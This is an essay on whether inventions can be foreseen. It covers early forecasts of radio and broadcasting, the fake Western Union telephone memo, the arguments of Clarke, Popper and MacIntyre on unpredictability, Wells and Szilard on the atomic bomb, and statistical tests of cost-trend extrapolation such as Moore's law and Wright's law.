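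The inventor David Hughes had a device before physicists accepted the effect it used. From 1879 he sent signals without a wire from one part of a house to another, almost certainly by radio waves, but others discouraged him from continuing. The public heard little about this until twenty years later, when Fahie published an account in *A History of Wireless Telegraphy*. Fahie had written to the chemist William Crookes, who had witnessed the experiments.

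Crookes wrote the best-known forecast of radio in *Some Possibilities of Electricity*, an article in the Fortnightly Review of 1 February 1892. He pointed out that Hertz's waves, which are longer than light waves, pass through walls and London fog, which stop light. He saw in this "the bewildering possibility of telegraphy without wires". One operator could send out the waves in Morse code, and another could receive them with a suitable instrument. Three things remained to be discovered: easier ways to make waves of a chosen length, receivers that would respond to some wavelengths and ignore others, and ways to aim the waves. Signals already travelled a few hundred yards, and Crookes thought news of success might come "any day".

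Crookes was proved right within a few years. Guglielmo Marconi applied for a British patent on wireless telegraphy in 1896 and patented a system of tuning in 1900. Yet using radio waves to send messages was not obvious even to experts. Oliver Lodge, one of the two experimenters whose work Crookes cited, lectured on Hertz's discoveries at the Royal Institution in June 1894. His lecture notes take up the first 42 pages of his *Signalling Through Space Without Wires*, and he describes the later applications to telegraphy only after them.

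Crookes imagined the users as two friends. He noticed that a transmitter with a range of a mile would send waves that far in every direction, so anyone within that distance could listen. This makes broadcasting possible, but Crookes called it a "want of secrecy" and looked for ways to prevent it. The friends could aim the waves, write in code or agree on a private wavelength. In his example, they would use a wavelength of 50 yards, with a receiver that responded to anything from 45 to 55 yards.

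A short calculation shows how plentiful he thought wavelengths were. The number of waves per second is

frequency = speed of light ÷ wavelength

Wavelengths of 45 to 55 yards correspond to frequencies of about 6.0 to 7.3 million waves per second. This range is slightly wider than the entire AM band on a modern American radio, which has room for more than a hundred channels. Crookes would have given the whole range to one pair of friends. He did not foresee that so many people would want to transmit that governments would have to ration the wavelengths.

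The rest of the article was less successful. Crookes also told electricians to aim at "the control of the weather" and wondered whether England's rain could fall on fewer days.

### From private messages to broadcasting

For years after Crookes, many forecasters pictured radio as a way for two people to talk privately. *The Wireless Age* (1901), in the Los Angeles Times, quotes a letter in which a correspondent of the London Spectator predicted that people would carry wireless telephones and tune them to reach a single person, for example at "tone No. 39,451". A year earlier, Watkins had also forecast a conversation between two people, a husband in mid-Atlantic and his wife.

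The magazine Punch joked about the same idea in a cartoon dated 26 December 1906, one of its "Forecasts for 1907". A man and a woman sit near each other in a park, each with a personal wireless set that prints messages on paper tape. The caption explains that they are not communicating with each other. She is receiving a love message, and he is receiving racing results. Revolutions in Communication's *The Retro-Future of Communication* interprets the cartoon as a warning that communication can isolate people, which still seems perceptive. Thousands of people would have wanted the same racing results at the same moment, but the artist drew them as a telegram to one man rather than a broadcast.

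The website also reports that Reginald Fessenden made the first radio-telephone broadcast, in Massachusetts, two days before the cartoon's date. But the evidence for this is weak because it comes largely from a letter Fessenden wrote in 1932.

Other people had already understood broadcasting, but they expected to do it by telephone. According to American Heritage, an audience in New York at an early public demonstration heard "Yankee Doodle" played on an organ in Boston. The novelist Edward Bellamy imagined people in slippers and dressing gowns choosing among the day's entertainments in every city on Earth. From 1893 a company in Budapest offered news, stock prices, theatre and concerts by telephone, and it eventually gained more than six thousand subscribers.

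Early radio was poorly suited to this use. Marconi's equipment sent dots and dashes, which a listener at home would have had to decode, and it could not carry music. Its best customers were people whom no wire could reach, such as ships' crews, who were "the first to benefit" from radio according to The History of the Twentieth Century's *The Radio Music Box* (2021). Forecasters in 1892 or even 1906 therefore had a reason to think of messages first, but forecasters had less reason to do so by the mid-1910s, when radio could carry voices and music.

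The best-known forecast of broadcasting is the "Radio Music Box" memo by David Sarnoff, then a young manager at American Marconi. He proposed making radio a "household utility" like the piano or phonograph. A transmitter with a range of 25 to 50 miles would send music, lectures and baseball scores to boxes that cost about $75. If one million of the country's 15 million families bought one, the company would take in $75 million. Sarnoff noted that people had already tried to send music into homes by wire and failed.

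The date of this memo is uncertain. Sarnoff said he wrote it in 1915, and Hagley's *Who Was David Sarnoff?* still gives that year. A 1938 history of radio printed the text as a 1916 memo. But the historian Louise Benjamin, whose research Haskins summarises in *Radio Music Box Memo*, found no detailed version earlier than a report Sarnoff wrote in January 1920. She did find a short note of 8 November 1916, in which Sarnoff reminded his superior, Edward Nally, of "my 'music box scheme'" and said his faith in it had grown. So Sarnoff had some such idea by 1916, but nobody can show that he had worked out the details by then.

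The note also shows that Nally wrote back the next day, saying "we should at once take steps to protect our interests" and offering to discuss the idea in connection with an agreement with a gramophone company. This contradicts the popular story, told in PBS's *About Sarnoff*, that he "quickly rejected" it. A much-copied line in which Sarnoff's associates dismiss the music box as worthless usually appears without a name, document or exact date.

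Sarnoff may not have been the first to think of it either. Early Radio History points out that in the autumn of 1916 the inventor Lee de Forest was already broadcasting daily from a station in New York, where Sarnoff worked. De Forest's audience was mostly amateurs, with some ships' operators. Sarnoff's contribution was to see that ordinary families would pay to listen too.

The industry took several more years to act on this. Lang, who helped audit the Radio Corporation of America (RCA) in the summer of 1920, after it had taken over American Marconi, recalled in *A Young Man Named Sarnoff* that its budget for 1921 still assumed that its business would be messages across the ocean. Sales of home receivers then grew so quickly from 1922 that Sarnoff's figure of one family in fifteen came to look too low. His revenue estimate was closer, since American Heritage's *1920s Radio Corporation Of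 America* puts RCA's sales at more than $80 million by the mid-1920s. He wrongly expected receiver sales to pay for the programmes. An RCA committee later concluded that the company could not support broadcasting without advertising.

### The telephone and a fake memo

The telephone is a useful check because it has the most famous story of an expert who failed to see the future. In 1876, the story goes, Alexander Graham Bell's backers offered his patent to the telegraph company Western Union for $100,000, and an internal committee called the idea "idiotic on the face of it" and the device "hardly more than a toy".

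The memo is a fake. Wondermark's *True Stuff*, which builds on research by the historian Phil Lapsley, found no trace of it in newspapers from 1876 to 1900, or in any other document up to 1950. It seems to have first appeared in print in 1968, in an engineering journal. The man who published it explained later that he had combined two versions then circulating among engineers. People often describe the memo as addressed to Chauncey Depew, president of Western Union, but Depew was a railway lawyer in 1876 and never held that post. British Telephones' *Quotes on the Phone* reproduces another, quite differently worded version, supposedly from the minutes of the same meeting.

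There is some truth behind the story. Depew wrote in 1924 that Bell's backer and future father-in-law, Gardiner Hubbard, had offered him a sixth of the invention for $10,000. Depew asked William Orton, the real president of Western Union, who said it had no value "except as a toy". Orton added that if it did have value, his company owned an earlier patent by Bell's rival Elisha Gray, which would make Bell's worthless. Depew was recalling this nearly fifty years later, but Orton's "toy" remark had already appeared in a book in 1884.

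The offer to Western Union is harder to confirm. Hochfelder (2002), in *Constructing an Industrial Divide*, reports that Hubbard's letters suggest talks from October 1876 to December 1877, but the letterbooks of Western Union's presidents mention none before February 1878. Wondermark traces the $100,000 figure to what Bell's assistant, Thomas Watson, remembered in 1915. It also attributes the refusal partly to Orton's hatred of Hubbard, but Hochfelder found that the two were on friendly terms and that Orton once invited Hubbard home to dinner.

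Western Union's actions are better evidence than any of these recollections. It bought rival patents, hired Thomas Edison to design a telephone and put its own telephones into production. In 1879 it settled with Bell's investors, who kept the telephone business while Western Union kept the telegraph. Its executives would hardly have done this if they had thought the telephone was a mere toy. *WU v. Bell -- Orton v. Hubbard* (2010), a summary of a historian's article, also argues that Orton's decision came from his commitment to an existing business, not simply from a failure to see the telephone's potential. Western Union earned its money from short commercial messages, and early telephones worked only over short distances. Orton probably did underestimate how many households would want a telephone.

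American Heritage repeats a claim that the physicist Lord Kelvin announced in 1897 that "radio has no future". This quotation is also suspect. People at the time called the technology wireless telegraphy, not radio, and in 1898 Kelvin visited one of Marconi's stations and insisted on paying to send messages from it.

### What people missed

| | Electric telegraph | Wireless telegraphy | Broadcasting |
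|---|---|---|---|
| Function described | 1558, with magnetic needles | 1558, since the needles had no wire | By 1893, over telephone wires |
| Effect known | 1740s | Theory 1865, experiment 1887 | As for wireless telegraphy |
| Device proposed | 1753 | 1892 | Between 1916 and 1920, for the home |
| Device working | 1816 | 1879 in private, 1896 in public | By 1916, for amateurs |
| Main use widely understood | 1840s | About 1900, for ships | About 1922 |

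People foresaw both the electric telegraph and its effect. A well-read forecaster in 1800 could have predicted an electric telegraph by 1850 from published ideas alone. It was harder to make the telegraph reliable and find a customer for it, and neither happened until there were railways and better batteries.

People missed different things about radio depending on how far ahead they were looking. The same forecaster in 1800 could have wished for messages without wires by 1900, but had no reason to expect the waves that would carry them. By 1892, only four years before Marconi's patent, Crookes could name the effect and describe the device. But he didn't foresee how it would be used, and the rest of the industry took nearly thirty more years to see it.

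These histories make foresight look easier than it was, because historians start with an invention that succeeded and look for earlier descriptions of it. The same search would find many early descriptions of weather control and of wings that people could buy. Ronalds's contemporaries could have read about electric telegraphs among many other schemes, but nothing in 1816 showed that this was the one that would work.

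## Can a new kind of invention be predicted in principle?

Someone in 1816 could at least have described an electric telegraph. But several writers have argued that some inventions are impossible to describe in advance, because they depend on knowledge that does not exist yet. The science fiction writer Arthur C. Clarke drew this conclusion from the history of science, and the philosophers Karl Popper and Alasdair MacIntyre drew it mainly from logic. Their arguments give good reason to think that forecasters cannot know the full content of a discovery before anyone makes it, though they may still be able to say something useful about the inventions that will follow.

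### Failures of nerve and failures of imagination

In *Hazards of Prophecy* (1962), a chapter of his book *Profiles of the Future*, Clarke described two ways in which forecasters wrongly rule things out. In a failure of nerve, they have the relevant facts but will not accept what they imply. For example, the American astronomer Simon Newcomb claimed to have proved that people could not fly, although George Cayley and others had already published the basic facts of aeronautics. In a failure of imagination, forecasters reason correctly from all the available facts but do not allow for vital facts that are still undiscovered.

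Clarke's main example of a failure of imagination is the French philosopher Auguste Comte, who wrote in 1835 that people could learn the shapes, distances and motions of heavenly bodies but never their chemistry. Within fifty years of Comte's death, most astronomers were doing astrophysics, because the spectroscope let them identify chemical elements from starlight.

Clarke argued that some inventions depend on undiscovered facts, which nobody can anticipate. Such discoveries have often let people get round obstacles that looked impossible to overcome, so he thought any picture of the future that ignores them must be wrong. He concluded that "the real future is not logically foreseeable".

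The second step is the weakest, and Comte is a poor example of it. Clarke excused him because "no one could have imagined" the spectroscope. But in the 1810s the German optician Joseph Fraunhofer mapped hundreds of dark lines in the spectrum of sunlight and also saw lines in starlight. In 1826 the English inventor William Henry Fox Talbot suggested that chemists could find out what a flame contained by looking at its spectrum. Comte could not have known the answer, because Gustav Kirchhoff and Robert Bunsen explained how the dark lines in sunlight were related to the bright lines in flames only around 1860, but some of the facts were already in print when he declared the question closed for ever.

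Scientists have also predicted things that nobody had yet observed. Science News lists radio waves and many chemical elements and subatomic particles as examples. Dmitri Mendeleev left gaps in his periodic table and described the elements that would fill them. A chemist found one of these, gallium, in 1875.

Such predictions need a theory that already covers the undiscovered thing, so Clarke's argument holds only for facts that no existing theory predicts. His best example is X-rays, which Wilhelm Röntgen discovered in 1895. Clarke thought not even the most daring prophet had suggested looking inside a living body.

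According to Clarke's first law, a distinguished but elderly scientist who calls something possible is almost certainly right, and one who calls it impossible is very probably wrong. This partly reflects the failings of old scientists, but there is also a logical reason. One success disproves a claim of impossibility, whereas a claim that something is possible, with no date attached, can always come true later. People also remember the scientists who wrongly ruled out aeroplanes better than those who rightly ruled out perpetual motion.

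In a later talk about life in 2001, Clarke used "failure of imagination" more loosely, applying it to a British Post Office engineer who said that Britain did not need the telephone because it had plenty of messenger boys. The telephone already existed, so the engineer was not missing a vital fact. He failed to see a new use, a mistake he could have avoided without any scientific breakthrough.

### Inventions that would have baffled Leonardo

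Clarke also proposed a test for telling foreseeable inventions from unforeseeable ones, which was to ask whether Archimedes, Leonardo da Vinci, Galileo or Benjamin Franklin could have understood the device. He thought any of them could have understood a car, a diesel engine or a helicopter after getting over their surprise at the workmanship, but not a television set, an electronic computer, a radar installation or a nuclear reactor, because they lacked the necessary concepts.

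Even a simple invention can be hard to predict. In principle, an early atomic bomb worked by banging two lumps of metal together, but a physicist of 1890 would have called this magic and could have explained exactly why it was impossible. Clarke's third law, that any sufficiently advanced technology is indistinguishable from magic, expresses the same idea. His second law advises people to find the limits of the possible by going a little way past them. The University of Warwick's *Clarke's Third Law* dates the full set of three laws to the book's 1973 revision.

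Clarke sorted inventions and discoveries into two lists, expected and unexpected. The expected list, given in Rule Forty-Two's *Welcome to the Future*, includes cars, flying machines, submarines, spaceships, telephones and robots. It also includes invisibility, immortality, telepathy and communication with the dead, so an item's presence on the list is not evidence that it can be made. The unexpected list includes X-rays, electronics and carbon dating.

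The technology writer Kevin Kelly points out in The Technium's *Expected and Unexpected Inventions* that Clarke seems to have judged for himself what would have perplexed a brilliant person in the past, without using data such as the first mention of each invention in old books. Kelly made his own lists in the same way and admits that they are subjective. He counts genetically modified crops as expected because they are breeding by another means, and the World Wide Web because people had long wanted a universal library. He thinks DNA fingerprinting would have seemed mysterious.

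Kelly suspects that an invention seems expected when it has a familiar analogy that people can picture. He writes that almost nothing a pill could do would surprise us, since we already know what it is to swallow one. He predicts that the most unexpected inventions of the future will use forces people cannot see. He can make this forecast about where surprises will come from without knowing what they will be.

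Another weakness of Clarke's test is that understanding a device is easier than thinking of it. Any coachman of 1800 would have understood Shillibeer's omnibus at a glance, but this does not show that he could have predicted it. Conversely, in 1900 Watkins's experts predicted live pictures from abroad, although few of them could have explained how a modern television works.

Whether a device would have baffled people in the past depends on how it is described. Clarke put the electronic computer among the devices that would baffle anyone born before the twentieth century. Yet he also praised the English mathematician Charles Babbage, who worked out the principles of automatic computing in the nineteenth century and tried to build a machine from cogs and gears. A dozen years after Babbage died, his biographer wrote that the machine would "doubtless" remain a theoretical possibility for ever.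 A transistor would have puzzled Babbage, but a machine that did calculations step by step would not. The test shows whether people had the concepts to explain how a device works, but not whether they could have foreseen what it would do.

### Popper's argument from future knowledge

Popper was attacking what he called historicism, the belief that scientific laws let people predict the course of history. Marxism was one of his main targets. The blogger naimisha_forest, in *Can we predict the future course of history?*, quotes the 1957 preface to *The Poverty of Historicism*, where Popper explained that he had earlier shown historicism to be "a poor method" without refuting it. He then offered a refutation in three steps:

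1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of human history.
2. We cannot predict, by rational or scientific methods, how our scientific knowledge will grow.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of human history.

Few people would deny the first premise, since the railway and radio both depended on new knowledge and changed how people lived. The second premise is more controversial. Popper's reason was that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow", because if we could, we would know it already.

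Mises Wire's *Popper and the Course of History* objects that this is true only by definition. Popper defines future knowledge as what people will know later and do not know now, so nobody knows it now. In the article's example, a professor tells students that they will get some exam questions wrong, because nobody can know the answer to a question they don't know the answer to. The professor has not shown that the exam contains any such questions. Likewise, Popper's definition cannot show that people will ever learn something that nobody today could have predicted.

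The objection is sound, but it barely weakens Popper's practical conclusion. The same article accepts that past discoveries included an enormous amount that no one anticipated, and that this will probably continue. This evidence does not logically prove the second premise, but it suggests that the premise is probably true.

A harder problem is that Popper's argument treats knowledge as something people either have or lack. Maxwell's theory implied radio waves 22 years before Hertz began to produce them. It seems reasonable to say that Maxwell knew something about radio waves in 1865, but not everything Hertz later showed. Forecasters often work with partial knowledge of this kind.

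The conclusion is also stronger than the premises support. New knowledge can strongly influence history without influencing all of it. A forecaster in 1800 who knew nothing about steam could still have predicted that people in 1870 would travel to trade and visit relatives. Popper accepted this point, writing in the same preface that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that the growth of knowledge may affect it. McDonough likewise argues that the argument refutes only certain forms of historicism, specifically "scientific" ones.

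Popper therefore gives us good reason to distrust anyone who claims to know the whole course of the distant future. But we cannot use his argument to identify which forecasts will fail. To do that, a forecaster has to judge how much each forecast depends on discoveries that nobody has made. A forecast of what will power vehicles in 2200 depends on such discoveries far more than a forecast of whether people will still visit their relatives.

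### Predicting the wheel

MacIntyre's version, in *After Virtue* (1981), is about inventions in particular. He borrows an example from Popper in which someone in the Stone Age predicts that a person will invent the wheel within ten years. A friend asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and in doing so invents the wheel, then realises that nobody else can now invent it.

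The argument behind the story goes like this:

1. To predict an invention, you have to say what it is.
2. If the invention involves a radically new concept, you can say what it is only by working out that concept.
3. Working out the concept is the same as making the invention.
4. So nobody can predict a radically new invention before someone makes it.

MacIntyre anticipated the objection that people predicted aeroplanes. He answered that anyone who knows about birds and machines can combine the two into the idea of a flying machine, so the idea is new but not radically new. He also counted only predictions based on good reasons, so a fortune-teller who happens to mention flying has not predicted the aeroplane in his sense.

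The third premise works for the wheel because the idea is most of the invention, and a carpenter can make a wheel from a description. Many other inventions are easier to describe than to make. "C. M." described an electric telegraph in 1753, but the first one that could have been of much practical use was probably the line Ronalds built 63 years later. Rule Forty-Two gives an example closer to the wheel. The novelist Robert Heinlein described the waterbed and remote-controlled mechanical hands before anyone else had, so his predictions came close to being inventions, although somebody still had to make the devices.

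The first premise is also doubtful, for a reason found in MacIntyre's own book. He later argues that people cannot predict decisions they have not yet made, then considers a chess player whose identical twin always makes the same moves. On hearing that the twin faced the same position yesterday, the player can predict "I will make the move my twin made" without knowing whether that means moving the knight or the bishop. MacIntyre concludes that we cannot predict such decisions under the descriptions we are choosing between, but may be able to predict them under another description.

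The same distinction applies to inventions. Our Stone Age forecaster could have predicted that someone would find an easier way to move heavy loads over land. The forecaster could have done this without mentioning a rim or spokes, and so without inventing the wheel. A good forecaster might even have supported the prediction by noting that people already used sledges and would benefit from something better.

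MacIntyre added an argument from mathematics. He imagined a computer program that could identify some of the unproved statements mathematicians would prove within ten years. The logician Alonzo Church had shown that no procedure can decide, for every statement in a system rich enough for arithmetic, whether the system can prove it. MacIntyre inferred that nobody could write the program, and that the future of mathematics is therefore unpredictable.

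MacIntyre's inference from Church's result does not work, because he asked his program to identify only some of the statements. Church's result rules out a method that gives the right answer for every statement, but it leaves open one that succeeds on a limited set or assigns each statement a reasonable probability of being proved. Later in the chapter, MacIntyre said he had not strictly proved that the unpredictable could never become predictable.

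The wheel argument still applies to an invention if the only hard part is coming up with the idea. Nobody can fully describe such an invention, with good reasons to believe it will work, much before someone thinks of it. But most of the inventions in this history also needed materials, money, customers or a physical effect, and a forecaster could describe some of these inventions long before those needs were met.

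### Saying less about an invention

The philosopher Nicholas Rescher agrees with Popper that nobody can predict a discovery in detail, but he allows less detailed predictions. In *The problem of future knowledge*, Rescher (2012) explains this as a trade-off between detail and security. If a tree looks about 25 feet tall, we can be quite sure that it is between 20 and 30 feet tall. We can be completely certain that it is between one inch and a hundred yards tall, but that estimate is too vague to be useful. Similarly, we might predict that scientists will solve a certain problem without being able to say how.

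One way to give up detail is to make a functional forecast, which predicts what a machine will do but not how it will work. Mises Wire notes that some people in the early twentieth century predicted television without understanding how to make a set. The thirteenth-century friar Roger Bacon went much further. Clarke quotes a passage in which Bacon expected ships that one man could steer, fast chariots that no animal pulled, and machines for flying and for walking on the sea bed. Clarke says that everything in the passage has come true, which is a little generous. Bacon was right about flight, but his flying machine had wings that beat the air like a bird's, and most aircraft don't fly that way. Clarke also calls the passage "more an act of faith than of logic", and Bacon gave no reason to expect any of these machines by a particular date.

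A forecaster can also predict that researchers will find more things of a certain kind without saying which ones. Rescher tells how Louis Pasteur, while studying chicken cholera, accidentally gave some chickens a weak culture of the disease. They fell ill but recovered, and when he later gave them a culture strong enough to kill ordinary chickens, they stayed healthy. Nobody could have predicted this accident, but someone in 1870 could reasonably have expected vaccines against other diseases, because doctors had vaccinated people against smallpox since the 1790s.

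Once scientists know the physical effect, a forecaster can often work out the mechanism, as Crookes did with radio in 1892. MacIntyre would say that the radical novelty lay in Maxwell's physics and that Crookes only combined existing ideas. That is fair, but it makes MacIntyre's argument much less worrying for forecasters, because the least predictable step may come years or decades before the invention, leaving time for a good forecast.

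Rescher also claims that the more important an innovation is, the harder it is to predict, because being unpredictable is part of what makes it important. This is partly circular. The electric telegraph was important because of what people did with it, and it would be no less important if we found ten more writers who had predicted it.

Clarke made a similar claim in a 1964 BBC programme, which Kelly discusses in The Technium's *The Futurist's Dilemma*. Clarke said that if a prediction sounds reasonable, it is probably wrong, because the real future will be fantastic. He then predicted, correctly, that you would be able to call a man without knowing whether he was in Tahiti, Bali or London. He also predicted that people in cities would stop commuting and communicate instead, but on the whole they still commute. Both predictions were bold for 1964, so a viewer could not have used boldness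 to tell which would come true.

### Could anyone have predicted the atomic bomb?

Clarke thought the atomic bomb was the clearest case of an invention that nobody could have foreseen. He accepted that some scientists had expected to release the energy of the atom, but thought they imagined doing it with complicated electrical machines. The discovery, published in 1939, that uranium atoms can split made much simpler devices possible. Clarke wrote that "no scientist could ever have predicted them" and that any who had would have been laughed at.

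H. G. Wells had already described atomic bombs in his 1914 novel *The World Set Free*. He took much of his science from a book on radium by the chemist Frederick Soddy, who had worked with Rutherford on radioactivity. Physicists knew by then that radium gives off a great deal of energy, but very slowly. Wells asked what would happen if people could speed this up. In his story, a scientist solves the problem in 1933, atomic engines follow in the 1950s, and airmen drop atomic bombs on cities in a war in 1956.

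Wells correctly predicted the atomic bomb's name, energy source and effect on cities, but not how it would work. His bombs contain a fictional element called Carolinum and keep exploding for weeks, releasing half their energy in the first seventeen days. He made a good functional forecast with some physics behind it, but he had no way to know that anyone could build such a weapon.

His success should also be weighed against other writers' failures. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction observes that most early prediction stories were about future wars, weapons and invasions, and that few were correct. Generous grading can make correct predictions look more common than they are. Rule Forty-Two, for example, counts the "Permanent Death Gas" in a 1933 Wells novel as close enough to the atomic bomb. By that standard, almost any terrible weapon could count as a prediction of nuclear weapons.

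Many experts rejected the idea of atomic energy. Rescher quotes the Nobel-winning physicist Robert Millikan, who replied to Soddy's speculations about atomic bombs that there was very probably no "appreciable amount of available subatomic energy to tap". Times Higher Education's *Galactic gadgetry* (1995) recalls that a series of essays about the future published in London in the 1920s included the prediction that atomic energy would be impossible.

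The most famous sceptic was Ernest Rutherford, who discovered the atomic nucleus. According to a report in The Times, he said in a speech in September 1933 that a single collision might release much more energy than the particle that caused it had carried. But almost all the particles missed, so on average the experimenter lost energy. Anyone who expected to get power this way, he said, was "talking moonshine". Clarke says that Rutherford failed to consider that a nuclear reaction might release more energy than it took to start, but the Times report suggests that he did consider it.

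The Hungarian physicist Leo Szilard, then a refugee in London, read the report and soon thought of a way round the problem. Physicists had discovered the neutron the year before. It has no electric charge, so an atom's nucleus does not repel it. Szilard reasoned that if some element released two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, each of these could set off another reaction, and so on:

neutrons after n steps = 2ⁿ

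After 80 steps there would be more than 10²⁴ neutrons, nearly half the number of atoms in a kilogram of uranium. Experimenters would need to start only the first reaction, so it would no longer matter that most of Rutherford's particles missed.

In 1934 Szilard applied for a patent that described this chain reaction. It also explained that the material had to be above a critical size, because too many neutrons would escape through the surface of a smaller piece, and that above this size it could explode. This is the principle behind Clarke's two lumps of metal, each too small to explode alone. Szilard described it more than four years before anyone announced that uranium could split. He had read *The World Set Free* in 1932, and later said that because of Wells he knew what the idea would mean and wanted to keep the patent secret. He assigned it to the British Admiralty in 1936.

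Szilard did not know which element would work. He first hoped it would be beryllium and later tried indium, but neither worked. The German chemist Ida Noddack came closer to the answer in 1934, when she suggested that uranium nuclei might be breaking into several large pieces when experimenters fired neutrons at them. She had little evidence, and other scientists largely ignored her.

Once physicists knew about fission, a magazine writer could describe an atomic bomb before one was built. In 1944 *Astounding Science Fiction* published "Deadline", a story by Cleve Cartmill about a weapon made from uranium-235. The story resembled the secret American bomb project closely enough that security agents investigated the magazine. A University of Warwick essay cites the affair as evidence that science fiction discussed atomic weapons long before most people knew about them.

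| Date | What physicists knew | What someone predicted | Years before the first bomb |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1914 | Radioactive atoms contain a great deal of energy | Atomic engines and bombs | 31 |
| 1934 | Neutrons can enter a nucleus | A chain reaction with a critical size, in an unidentified element | 11 |
| 1944 | Neutrons split uranium, which releases more neutrons | A uranium-235 bomb | 1 |

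Clarke was therefore wrong that no scientist could have predicted the bomb. But nobody had good grounds for choosing uranium before the end of 1938, and even Szilard came to doubt that he would find a suitable element. That December, after his experiments with indium failed, he wrote to the Admiralty to suggest withdrawing the patent. The same month, in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann found barium in uranium they had bombarded with neutrons, the first clear evidence that its atoms had split.

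## When does extending a trend work?

Nobody could have predicted the atomic bomb by extending a trend, because there were no earlier atomic bombs to plot. But products that people have made for years leave records of cost and performance, which researchers can use to test how accurate such forecasts would have been. Over ten or twenty years, the method predicts costs fairly well, as long as the forecaster allows for large errors. Over longer periods, a new mechanism may replace the old one, or people may stop wanting what the trend measures.

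### Four curves

The simplest curve assumes that a quantity changes by the same percentage every year:

cost after t years = starting cost × e^(μt)

Here e is about 2.718, and μ is the yearly rate of change, which is negative when cost is falling. If μ is −0.10, cost falls by about a tenth each year and halves about every seven years. Forecasters call this a generalised Moore's law, after Gordon Moore of the chip maker Intel, who predicted that the number of transistors on a chip would double every two years.

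The American engineer Theodore Wright proposed a different rule in 1936, after studying what it cost to build aircraft. In Wright's law, or the experience curve, cost depends on how many units people have ever made:

cost = cost of the first unit × (total made so far)^(−b)

Under Wright's law, each doubling of cumulative production multiplies the unit cost by 2^(−b), so if b is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20 per cent. If a factory stands idle for five years, Moore's law predicts that its product will be cheaper afterwards, while Wright's law predicts no change.

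An S-shaped curve adds a ceiling. Growth starts slowly, speeds up and then levels off:

performance = ceiling ÷ (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

In this formula, k sets how steep the curve is, and t₀ is the date when performance reaches half the ceiling. Tsai and colleagues reviewed 25 studies of trend extrapolation and found that growth curves of this general type remain popular, but early data give very little information about the ceiling. Suppose two curves both start at 1 and grow by about 10 per cent a year at first, but one has a ceiling of 100 and the other a ceiling of 1,000. After ten years they reach 2.67 and 2.71, and few real measurements are precise enough to distinguish them. After a century they reach about 100 and 957.

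An envelope curve follows the best performance that any available technology offers:

envelope at time t = highest value among all technologies at time t

When coaches stopped getting faster, the envelope for land travel kept rising because railways took over. Extending an envelope is a quantitative form of functional forecasting, because the forecaster assumes that something will replace the present technology when it reaches its limit but doesn't specify what.

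### Testing Moore's law on 53 products

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested the first of these curves by making forecasts from past dates, using only the data available at the time. They gathered records for 66 products, mostly from a Santa Fe Institute database, and kept the 53 whose costs had clearly fallen. Costs fell by about 2 per cent a year for American milk, 39 per cent for transistors and 57 per cent for DNA sequencing.

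Instead of fitting a line through all the points, they treated the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift:

log cost this year = log cost last year + μ + a random shock

If a product suddenly costs 20 per cent more than expected, a forecaster who fits a line expects the cost to return to that line. In the random walk the shock is permanent, so the forecaster starts again from the new cost and adds the usual yearly change.

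For each product and each possible year, Farmer and Lafond took the latest six years of costs, worked out the average yearly change and extended it by up to 20 years. This gave them 6,391 forecasts to compare with what happened. In the simplest version of their model, the typical error in the logarithm of cost is

typical error = K × √(τ + τ²/m)

K is the typical size of a yearly shock, τ is the horizon in years, and m is the number of yearly changes in the record. The τ under the root comes from shocks that accumulate after the forecast. The τ²/m comes from error in the estimated slope, and it is larger than τ when the horizon is longer than the record. The following table uses K = 0.15, the paper's value for solar panels, and shows the factor by which the cost would typically be above or below the forecast.

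| Horizon | Record of 5 yearly changes | Record of 33 yearly changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 year | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| 5 years | 1.6 | 1.4 |
| 10 years | 2.3 | 1.7 |
| 20 years | 4.5 | 2.3 |

A short record hardly affects a forecast of next year's cost, but over 20 years it roughly doubles the typical error factor. At 50 years, the same formula gives a factor of more than 5 for the long record and about 34 for the short one, although Farmer and Lafond tested nothing beyond 20 years.

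The actual errors grew with the horizon much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted. A shock in one year tended to carry over into the next, so Farmer and Lafond added a correlation between neighbouring years. A correlation parameter of 0.63 matched the errors well, but they had chosen it to do so, and averaging the separate estimates for each product gave only 0.25. The records were too short for them to tell which value was closer to the truth. Beyond about 11 years, there were also signs that progress was slightly slower than forecast.

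Products that improved quickly, which are the ones people most want forecasts for, were also harder to predict. The yearly shocks were about 0.02 for milk, 0.24 for transistors and 0.83 for DNA sequencing.

The test is impressive, but it makes trend extrapolation look more reliable than it would be in practice. Farmer and Lafond dropped 13 products, including nuclear electricity, crude oil and refined sugar, because their costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. A forecaster at the start of the record would not have known to leave them out. Of the 53 products that remained, 39 are chemicals and metals, and many of the chemical records stop around 1972, when the Boston Consulting Group published the book they come from, just before the oil price shock of 1973. The test also covers only production costs, so it cannot show whether people will still want a product later.

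### The price of a solar panel in 2030

Farmer and Lafond applied their method to solar panels, which cost $256 per watt of capacity in 1956 and $0.82 in 2013. From 1980 the price fell by about 10 per cent a year, so μ is −0.10. To forecast the price in 2030, 17 years ahead, the forecaster extends this rate:

0.82 × e^(−0.10 × 17) = about $0.15 a watt

The simple error formula gives a typical error of 0.15 × √(17 + 17²/33), or about 0.76, in the logarithm of the price. Allowing for shocks that carry over raises this to about 1.03. Going two typical errors either side of the central forecast gives a range from 2 cents to about $1.18 a watt. The central forecast is a fall of 1.7 in the logarithm, or about 1.65 typical errors, so there is roughly a 5 per cent chance that panels will cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013. The forecaster can be fairly confident that the price will fall, but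 much less confident about how far.

By late 2024 Chinese factories were selling solar panels for roughly 10 US cents a watt. This was below the central forecast for that year, 27 cents in 2013 money, but within the forecast range of about 6 cents to $1.28. Many manufacturers were losing money by then, so part of the fall in price may not last.

### Does time or output lower costs?

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress* (2013), Nagy, Farmer and colleagues compared six proposed laws on 62 technologies, again by forecasting from past dates. In their summary, quoted in *Technological Parasitism* (2019), Wright's law forecast best and "Moore's law is not far behind". The square root of the error in the logarithm of cost grew linearly with the forecasting horizon, typically by 2.5 per cent a year. Farmer and Lafond describe the two laws as roughly tied. They also argue that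 the comparison used fitted lines, which forecast less accurately than a random walk over short horizons.

A later comparison, *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017), did use random walks and found that Wright's law was only slightly better. When one law's cost forecast was too low, the other's usually was too.

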